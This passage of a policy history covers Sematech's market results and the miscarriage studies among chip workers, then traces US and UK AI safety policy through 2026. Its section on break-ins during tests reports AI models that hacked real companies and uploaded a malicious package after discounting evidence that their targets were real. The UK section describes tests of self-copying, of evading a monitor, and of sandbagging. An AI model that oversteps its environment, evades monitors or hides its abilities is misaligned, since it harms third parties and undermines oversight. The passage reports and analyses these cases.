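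It had also become harder to say which chips were American. GAO listed nine recent alliances between Sematech members and foreign firms, including one among IBM, Toshiba and Siemens to design a memory chip. Sematech's suppliers could also sell their new machines to Japanese chip makers, because they were too small to survive on American orders alone. Strengthening those suppliers would thus help Japanese chip makers too.

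Purchases and customer complaints are better evidence than world sales because they are much more closely tied to Sematech's work. Motorola had expected to buy most of the equipment for a new plant from foreign suppliers, but almost 80 percent of it would now be American. Intel planned to buy $150 million more of equipment and materials from American suppliers. In a 1990 customer survey, machine breakdowns dropped to sixth place among complaints, after nearly always ranking first for 15 years. However, Motorola and Intel wanted federal funding to continue, so they had reason to stress these changes.

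Market share does not measure the benefits taxpayers were meant to get, either. Before Congress voted, the Congressional Budget Office listed three public benefits that might justify the money: a secure base for defense, research that other chip firms could use, and cheaper, better computers for every industry. American firms could gain share without providing any of these, and computers could get cheaper even if those firms lost share. Congress had also set no test for when federal funding should end, though GAO suggested several, including parity with Japan in equipment, costs and yields.

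Sematech's reputation nevertheless grew with the industry's sales. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says it "helped revive" the industry. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* treats Sematech as a precedent for the much larger research center that Congress ordered in 2022.

### Miscarriages among chip workers

Chip makers were exposing workers to dangerous chemicals long before Japan became a threat. They used the poison gases arsine and phosphine to change the electrical properties of silicon, and strong acids and solvents to etch and clean it. Clean rooms filter their air to protect chips from dust, but Lécuyer (2017) explains in *From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water* that some plants recirculated this air to save energy, so workers breathed the same fumes repeatedly. In 1980 the state of California found that the illness rate in microelectronics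 was three times the average for all industries.

Labor activists in Silicon Valley publicized these dangers to try to unionize the plants. They failed, but companies hired safety engineers and tightened their handling of chemicals. Injuries and illnesses fell sharply in the first half of the 1980s, while American firms were losing the market to Japan. This is good evidence that Japanese competition did not make safety improvements impossible.

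The companies had paid less attention to slower kinds of harm. Digital Equipment, a computer maker that later joined Sematech, agreed to pay the epidemiologist Harris Pastides to study workers at one of its plants. Women there had miscarriages at twice the expected rate, according to *American Chipmakers Had a Toxic Problem. Then They Outsourced It*. Digital gave the results to its employees and to the Semiconductor Industry Association in November 1986, two months after the association had set up the task force that planned Sematech. The association therefore knew of a possible hazard while its members were defining the consortium's goals. None of the goals GAO describes concerns workers' health. The evidence was still thin, because the study covered only 34 pregnancies among production workers.

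The association paid for a much larger study. According to Gold, Eskenazi and colleagues in *The Semiconductor Health Study*, the industry first funded a panel of academic and government scientists, who wrote the call for proposals, reviewed the bids and chose a team led from the University of California, Davis. According to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*, the three-year study cost $3.8 million and covered 15,000 workers in seven states, and the university's researchers designed and ran it independently.

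*Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) reports the combined results. The team looked back at 904 pregnancies from 1986 to 1989 and compared women who worked in fabrication rooms, where the plants make the wafers, with women who worked elsewhere. After adjusting for age, smoking and other factors, they found a 43 percent higher risk of miscarriage in fabrication rooms. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 percent lower to 109 percent higher, so chance could explain the difference. The team also followed 403 women and tested their daily urine samples to detect pregnancies too early for the women to notice. In that group, the risk was 25 percent higher for fabrication workers, but with only 53 pregnancies the uncertainty was even greater.

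The stronger evidence came from comparing levels of exposure. Factories print patterns on chips using a light-sensitive film called photoresist. Many of its solvents contained ethylene-based glycol ethers, which were already known to harm reproduction in animals. Women exposed to any photoresist chemical had a 35 percent higher risk of miscarriage than unexposed women, and those with higher exposure had more than double the risk (confidence interval 30 to 240 percent higher). Schenker and colleagues concluded that the solvents probably caused miscarriages. The few air measurements they had were well below the legal limits, so a plant that obeyed the rules could still have been dangerous.

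IBM paid Johns Hopkins University for a third study, reported in 1992. It found more miscarriages among women in two clean-room areas, according to *Electronics Industry Fraud, Cancer and Birth Defects*, a page by the law firm Alexander Law Group that has a clear point of view. All three studies found more miscarriages. Employers funded all three, and the findings went against their interests.

### What Sematech, Congress and the industry did

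Sematech spent more on printing patterns on chips (lithography) than on any other stage of manufacturing. Of the $287 million it spent on outside research between 1988 and 1992, $108 million went to lithography, mainly to help two American firms build better printing machines. It also spent $12.8 million on "contamination-free manufacturing", which meant protecting chips from particles. The budget had no separate line for health or the environment, although some projects helped with both. By 1991 Sematech's laboratories had replaced arsine gas with solid arsenic, which is much less likely to spread through a plant after a leak.

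The Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labor and environmental groups, saw that Sematech could influence the whole industry by requiring safer chemicals in its development contracts for new equipment, because Sematech's members made about 80 percent of American chips. The coalition asked for dates by which the industry would phase out glycol ethers and other toxic chemicals. The Texas Observer (1991) reported that when the coalition's delegates toured the Austin site in 1991, a Sematech representative stood in front of a market share chart and told them, "We're at war with the Japanese." Sematech officials said they answered to the member companies and could not give them orders.

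The coalition then asked Congress, which had to decide in 1992 whether to keep funding Sematech, to make the environment an explicit goal and a budget item. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip*, Sematech was noncommittal and had not given the coalition a list of the hazardous substances it used. The campaigners admitted they had little political influence. That September, GAO gave Congress eight lessons to consider before funding other consortia. The lessons covered topics such as planning, suppliers and small firms, and none concerned health or the environment.

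Sematech spent more on these subjects soon afterward. In fiscal year 1994 it put more than $20 million into 46 projects with environmental, safety or health aims, according to the Research Triangle Institute's *Workshop on Pollution Prevention Research Needs for the Semiconductor and Electronic Industries* (1995), written for the Environmental Protection Agency. That would be about a tenth of a $200 million annual budget. But the total included work on saving water and cutting greenhouse gases, and some of the projects mainly served other purposes. The projects most relevant to the miscarriage findings were aimed at finding safer chemicals, including water-based photoresists. Member dues and DARPA grants funded Sematech, so taxpayers covered part of the cost.

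The change roughly matched what the campaigners had asked for, but that does not show they caused it. By then the health studies were finished, the Clean Air Act had become stricter in 1990, and chip makers could save money by using fewer chemicals. Sematech's managers valued the savings. When a Sematech subsidiary later opened an environment, safety and health center, it promised lower energy use and costs and higher productivity, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Sematech tackles green issues*.

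In April 1996 the National Science Foundation and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the industry's body for funding university research, announced a center for cleaner chip making at the University of Arizona. Each would pay $1 million a year for five years, and Sematech would add $750,000 to start it. The center's researchers would look for safe replacements for the old solvents and ways to use less water and energy.

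By then most chip makers had voluntarily stopped using ethylene-based glycol ethers, according to the foundation, but its announcement wrongly describes these solvents as fluorocarbons, so it is not the best evidence. They had not stopped quickly. *IBM Women Chip Workers / Glycol Ethers / Miscarriages* (Barzilai, 1992) reports the campaign's figures from federal data, in which American chip makers' releases of glycol ethers rose from 586,000 pounds in 1987 to 751,000 pounds in 1990. Releases do not measure what workers breathed, and production was growing, but the figures give no sign that chip makers cut their use in the first years after Digital's warning.

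Much of the world's chip production had meanwhile moved to Asia, and the hazard may have moved with it. *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) found more miscarriages among South Korean microelectronics workers. A later Korean study, *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*, found no significant increase overall, but about twice the odds for packaging workers whose pregnancies began before 2008. American chip plants are growing again, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry's Environment, Health, and Safety Practices* (2024) gives a forecast that their output will triple between 2022 and 2032.

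## What has happened to federal AI safety work in the United States since leadership became the goal?

Congress agreed to help pay for Sematech when American chip makers were trying to catch up with Japan, but AI policy started from a position of leadership. On February 11, 2019, President Donald Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019), an executive order that declared the United States the world leader in AI research and use and directed federal agencies to keep it there. It asked them to favor AI in their research budgets, share more federal data with researchers and train workers. The order did not name a rival, but it aimed to protect American AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", which in 2019 chiefly meant China.

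Trump treated safety as a condition for growth. One of his five principles was to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment" of AI so that new industries could form. The phrase suited both people who wanted more testing and people who wanted fewer barriers. Another principle was to foster public trust so that Americans could get the full benefit of the technology. Trump also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, 180 days to plan federal work on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. NIST had to look for ways to make the United States a leader in writing those standards. Britain's trade department had hoped for something similar with safety-critical software thirty years earlier.

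### How a leadership law produced a safety framework

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defense policy bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, according to a law firm's summary, *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*.

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists "continued United States leadership" in AI research and development as its first purpose and leading the world in developing and using trustworthy AI as its second. Congress wanted agencies to support research on subjects including safety, security and bias. It created a committee to advise the president on how competitive the country was in AI and whether the initiative dealt adequately with safety. The committee was also to follow progress toward artificial general intelligence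 (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), then an unusual subject for a statute.

In another part of the Act, Congress gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework was to define properties including safety, security, robustness, transparency and fairness. Congress also authorized NIST to study whether AI systems could "withstand unexpected inputs". Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) had warned DARPA in 1984 that AI systems might fail on such inputs, when DARPA's planners had no separate research on the problem.

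NIST published the framework in January 2023. Its opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, credits the 2020 Act and offers the advice to organizations of every size and in every sector. The framework has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. No law requires a hospital to follow them, but one that did so when considering software that looks for tumors in scans would decide who is responsible for the software, list the ways patients could come to harm, and test how often the software misses tumors in different groups of people. It would then correct the faults, limit the software's use or give it up.

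The framework was weak as regulation but hard to abolish, which became important two years later. Only Congress can release NIST from a duty that Congress imposed, whereas a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order in a day.

### Biden's order and the safety institute

President Joe Biden also wanted the United States to lead. In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), he wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead". But he defined leadership more broadly than Trump had, writing that it was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". It also meant developing safeguards and promoting them abroad, even among competitors. The first of Biden's eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure. Others covered workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and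 competition between companies.

The strongest requirement applied to companies developing what Biden called dual-use foundation models, large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. He said such a model might, for example, help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or make it possible to evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two risks are mainly security problems, and the third is a safety problem.

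Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make these companies report their training plans, their safeguards against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself.

To decide who had to report, Biden set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too, starting at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed such a cluster would reach the main training threshold in

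10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

The two reporting thresholds were consistent, because any cluster large enough to be reported could train a reportable model in weeks. At 30 percent of full speed, the smallest such cluster would take about 39 days.

The reporting rules required companies to inform officials but not to get their approval. A company could therefore report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Biden based the rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. So even in 2023, the government's firmest demand on AI developers relied on its national security powers.

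The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to develop tests and guidance. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before release.

### "Global AI dominance"

Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's order the same day, according to NIST's list of AI duties. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears in the new order only in the title of Biden's order.

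Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy of dominance. He did not ask them to consider anything else, including what harm a measure had been preventing. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the measures identified, and grant every available exemption while they did so. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called the Biden policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

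In the January order, Trump had also given his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving dominance, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July. According to the plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. "Ecosystem" here includes chips, data centers, models and applications. Winning therefore means having the biggest industry and getting other countries to build on American technology. This is close to Sematech's use of market share, although the plan gives no target figure or date. The plan also calls for the United States to have the most powerful systems and the most creative uses of them. At the launch, Trump declared that America had started the AI race and would win it, as CIO Dive reported.

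The table compares the main federal tasks before and after the change.

| Task | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's 2025 order and Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Mandatory | Dropped, leaving voluntary cooperation |
| Tests for help with hacking and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Required | Kept as national security evaluations |
| Evasion of human control | Named as a danger, with related tests to report | Dropped from the dangers named for testing, but research on control continues |
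| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A condition of federal research funding, for example through suppliers' attestations | Kept, with enforcement in place of voluntary attestation |
| Civil rights and fairness | One of eight principles | Dropped, with references to diversity removed from NIST's framework |
| Political bias and Chinese models | No comparable task | New tests for bias in federal purchases and for Chinese censorship |

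The DNA rule is the clearest case of a stricter safeguard. Laboratories can order custom DNA by mail, and a supplier that does not check its orders could send someone part of a dangerous virus. Biden wanted recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, and suggested that suppliers could confirm their own screening. The Action Plan recommended enforcement, checks on customers and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious ones. Because these were only recommendations, their effect depended on what agencies did next.

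The plan also addresses safety in the strict sense. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. It proposes that DARPA lead a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits) and robustness against inputs designed to fool it. The plan justifies this on military grounds, because unpredictable systems are difficult to use "in defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake". CPSR had used much the same observation to argue against military AI. DARPA expected in the 1980s that more intelligent programs would solve the problem, but the White House's 2025 plan would have the agency study it directly.

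The changes to NIST's framework were more political. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The instruction seems to have been aimed at the administration's supporters as much as at NIST. The framework survived because Congress had required it in the 2020 Act, which also listed fairness and bias among the framework's subjects.

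The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to limit state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Abiri recounts that supporters warned the United States would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not become law, but the Action Plan then recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving it federal AI funding. Supporters of the ban used competition with China to argue for removing safeguards, though some of the state laws concerned matters other than safety, and a few companies had commercial reasons to prefer one national rule.

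### From the safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. The description NIST (2025) gave its advisers begins with CAISI's role as companies' "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. CAISI remained part of NIST.

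The Action Plan gave CAISI much more work. The White House wanted it to test American frontier models for national security risks, including help with hacking and weapons, and to check Chinese models for censorship and backdoors. CAISI would also help gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, design standards for secure data centers and prepare the government for AI failures. These tasks combined security with tracking how the United States compared with its rivals.

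In a March 2026 presentation, CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed its five areas of work: encouraging the use of AI across the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The first three are about competitiveness and the last two about security. Research on dangerous model behavior could fit under secure deployment, but safety was no longer a separate area.

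The technical work changed less than its official labels. According to NIST (2026), CAISI's frontier assessment team tests the most capable models and develops ways to measure them. One thing it studies is partial progress on difficult tasks. If breaking into a test network takes ten steps, a model that completes nine is far closer to being dangerous than one that completes two, but a pass-or-fail test would score both as failures.

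The team also compares models by their average cost per success. In an invented example, a model that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $100 per success, while one that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs $200. Security officials can use this comparison to see how cheap an attack would be, and officials tracking competition with China can use it to see which country's models are better value.

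A second team manages agreements with companies and writes guidance on subjects such as securing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Department's directives, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CAISI therefore had agreements with more leading developers than the safety institute had in 2024. Its capacity was weaker, as neither team was hiring in September 2026.

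By then NIST had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The description in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely matches the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST uses "SI" for commercial systems in general, so the new wording does not mean the center has started preparing for machines beyond human control.

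### The Genesis Mission

The largest new federal AI program of this period, the Genesis Mission, uses AI for scientific research. The White House announced it in November 2025 to promote American dominance in AI, at first without a defined budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in scientific research. Kratsios wanted "the premier AI for science ecosystem in the world" (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

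The Genesis money will go to research awards, data and facilities, none of them specifically for safety, although a research award could pay for safety work. It will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Kratsios expected total federal spending on science to fall in 2027, and legislators asked him about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF had held up. The Action Plan had named NSF as a partner in DARPA's program on interpretability and control, so safety research may have to compete with Genesis for a shrinking budget.

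The Action Plan predicted that AI would help cure diseases but warned that it could also help people make dangerous pathogens. It proposed both automated laboratories and stricter screening of DNA orders. Stricter screening would therefore matter more if Genesis succeeded.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because its hacking ability had improved so sharply. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

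Anthropic made this decision, not the government, but federal officials were divided at the time. Some worried that such models would make cyberattacks faster, and others wanted to avoid slowing the industry. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, attribute the eventual policy change to new frontier models and call it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted AI rules.

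Trump almost signed an order in May. He postponed the ceremony because he feared that such a policy could dull America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Less than two weeks later, on June 2, he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to design a system that works as follows:

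1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
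4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

The last step resembles Project Glasswing. Trump also ordered officials to set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with industry, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He wrote that nothing in the section on model releases authorized a mandatory license or permit.

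The order addresses only one part of security, a model's ability to hack. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses, or that deceived its operators, would not be covered unless it could also hack well. Trump did not mention CAISI, which he had put in charge of evaluating frontier models a year earlier. The NSA would set the threshold, and the Commerce Department and NIST's director would be consulted. The safety institute had tested models openly enough to work with outside researchers, but the new benchmark is secret.

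### Export controls on Anthropic

The government soon added compulsory controls to the voluntary system. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technologies may go to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

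Biden's order required companies to give the government information, but its reporting rules still let them release their models. Trump's officials revoked that order as a barrier to leadership, and 17 months later they took two models off the market. The Commerce Department did this by unexpectedly using export controls to restrict an American company's own product. The Action Plan had treated those controls as a way to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from rivals.

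The public has little means of judging whether the decision was sound. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not give details of how the system worked. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publicly describing a model's hacking skills might help attackers. But outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company, or whether they consider safety at all.

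### The House bill on CAISI

On June 25, less than two weeks after Anthropic withdrew the models, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The new name would replace "Standards" with "Security" and would not restore "Safety".

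The bill could matter more than the name because a center established by statute would be harder to close, just as NIST's risk framework had been harder to remove than Biden's reporting rules. Lutnick could reorganize the safety institute with an announcement because no law defined its duties. The center's usefulness would also depend on money and staff. Obernolte himself thought the proposed $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but he withdrew it until legislators had a better idea of the cost. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many specialized experts the center could hire.

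The same committee approved support for training people to build trustworthy AI and a voluntary NIST program to track flaws in AI systems. Obernolte was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would give CAISI legal status and set safety rules for frontier models in exchange for limits on many state AI laws. Whether this would improve safety depends on details such as enforcement, since federal rules that officials rarely enforce could protect the public less than the state laws they replaced.

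### Break-ins during tests

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of software. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini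 hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These were safety failures, although the victims suffered something much like a security breach. No criminal directed the models. The testers asked the models to hack but made a mistake about where the hacking would happen, and the models continued when the evidence should have made them stop. CPSR had warned of this kind of failure in 1984.

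The June order does not deal with this well. The NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, but not whether it will notice that a target is real and stop. Two models with the same score could behave very differently after the same configuration error. Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous if the test network is not properly sealed, which gives officials a reason to set safety standards for the tests as well as for the models.

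### The president's statements in the fall

The president's public statements changed unevenly over the following weeks. On September 14 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'…*, 2026). Later that month, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On October 4 Trump created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'…*).

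In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed…*, 2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, he said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations…*, 2026).

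Trump moved from denying the risk to accepting that someone should manage it, but he still insisted on keeping ahead of China. An agreement with Xi would meet that condition in a way that purely American rules would not, because neither country would fall behind by adopting guardrails that the other also adopted. Putting an intelligence chief in charge also placed the subject under national security. It is hard to say how much the test incidents contributed, because the November elections and the talks with China also came shortly before the change.

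### Less safety, or safety as national security?

Paulo Carvao, a researcher at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the creation of CAISI as a real turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness, writing that "this one-letter shift is no accident" (Carvao, 2025). Abiri sees the change as part of a wider pattern called the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that moving a month faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

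Other supporters of AI safeguards were more hopeful. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the plan for recognizing that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks, but added that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

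They were all writing in the summer of 2025, and events over the following year supported the optimists on security. CAISI signed up more companies, the NSA received a formal role in testing, and the Commerce Department showed it would withdraw a model despite the objections a company would normally raise about lost sales. The administration also put interpretability and control on its research agenda, which Carvao's description leaves out.

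Carvao and Abiri were more accurate about safety in the narrower sense. Federal rules no longer require companies to report signs that a model can copy itself or escape human control. The government's published criteria for early access concern only hacking, and CAISI's stated priorities are competition and security. Testers at CAISI may still look for deception, and the classified work may cover more than the published rules. But a developer that found a model deceiving its operators in 2026 would have had less reason to tell the government than under Biden's order.

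The goal of leadership cannot explain this on its own. Trump set that goal in 2019, Congress put it first in the 2020 Act, and Biden kept it in 2023, and all three gave some attention to trustworthy AI. Policy changed sharply in January 2025, when officials began judging measures by whether they obstructed dominance. But Trump had just returned to office with a broad dislike of regulation and of Biden's policies, so the new definition of leadership may be a symptom of that dislike.

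The postponed ceremony in May 2026 is better evidence of competition's effect, because the same president considered a similar measure twice in two weeks. PBS reported that he delayed it because he feared losing the country's edge. He then signed a voluntary version. Competition therefore delayed the measure and may have helped keep it voluntary, but it did not stop him from acting once models could break into computers.

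## How have Britain and the European Union weighed safety against growth?

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own. Britain published detailed research aims before and after the change, and comparing them shows what the institute stopped studying.

### The institute's first remit

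According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. That November he announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

In her foreword to the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), technology secretary Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She meant that the technology had surprised everyone, whereas politicians usually mention Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, when they want their country to catch up with a rival. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances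 in AI.

The institute would test models, but it was not a regulator. It would not declare any model safe, and it would have no responsibility for release decisions. Officials also gave economic reasons for founding it. They expected people to use AI more if it was safer, and they wanted Britain to become a global center for safety research.

They planned to test for four kinds of risk: misuse by criminals and other attackers, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of human control. Harm to society included biased answers, discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to democracy. But the institute's early published results were narrower. One set, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, covered five language models already in public use and included no test for bias. The testers checked whether the models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or could act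 on their own in ways that people might struggle to control, and whether users could get around their safeguards.

Some politicians thought the government was already too cautious. SCL, a site on technology law, reports that a House of Lords committee found policy too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee warned that Britain would fall behind its competitors and come to depend on foreign companies unless it did more to promote the technology. But it also wanted more attention to near-term security and social risks.

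### A growth plan and a new name

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Clifford proposed special zones for data centers, a twentyfold increase in public computing by 2030 and a unit to support British AI companies. He also recommended continuing to expand the safety institute. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote that the government was building on its steps to ensure safety and could now harness AI's potential.

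Two weeks later, on February 14, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks AISI would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

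In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth's description fits the early tests better than the founding paper. The table compares that paper with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute wrote after the renaming.

| Risk | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
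|---|---|---|
| Hacking and dangerous science | Included | Included |
| Other crime | Not a separate subject | Has its own team |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included, with detailed plans |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included |
| Overreliance on AI, disruption of jobs | Not among the planned tests | Added in 2025 as "societal resilience" |
| Biased answers and discrimination | Included | Dropped |
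| Invasion of privacy | Included | Not among the six risk areas |

Research on loss of control, which is safety in the strict sense, became more detailed. AISI's researchers built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out a copy of an AI system while doing a legitimate job, without being detected by a second model. The researchers also planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently during tests to hide what it can or will do.

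A model might do this by misbehaving very rarely. Suppose that a model takes a harmful action once in every 10,000 uses, and that testers run it 1,000 times. Their chance of seeing the action at all is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 10 percent.

If the public then used the model a million times, the harmful action would happen about 100 times. Running more tests helps, but AISI was also studying ways to detect deception from a model's written reasoning and internal activity.

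AISI's agenda also includes work on safety cases, which the DATUM project tried to improve in the 1990s. Its researchers borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation for tracing the causes of accidents. In the summer of 2025, AISI backed the Alignment Project's fund for safety research. AISI has kept working on these subjects, although its name alone would suggest it had given them up.

Bias was the main subject the government cut from the institute's scope. One critic, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" by the cut and feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed. Kyle told Parliament that other officials in his department were dealing with bias. In a February 24 letter published by the UK government (2025), he added that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

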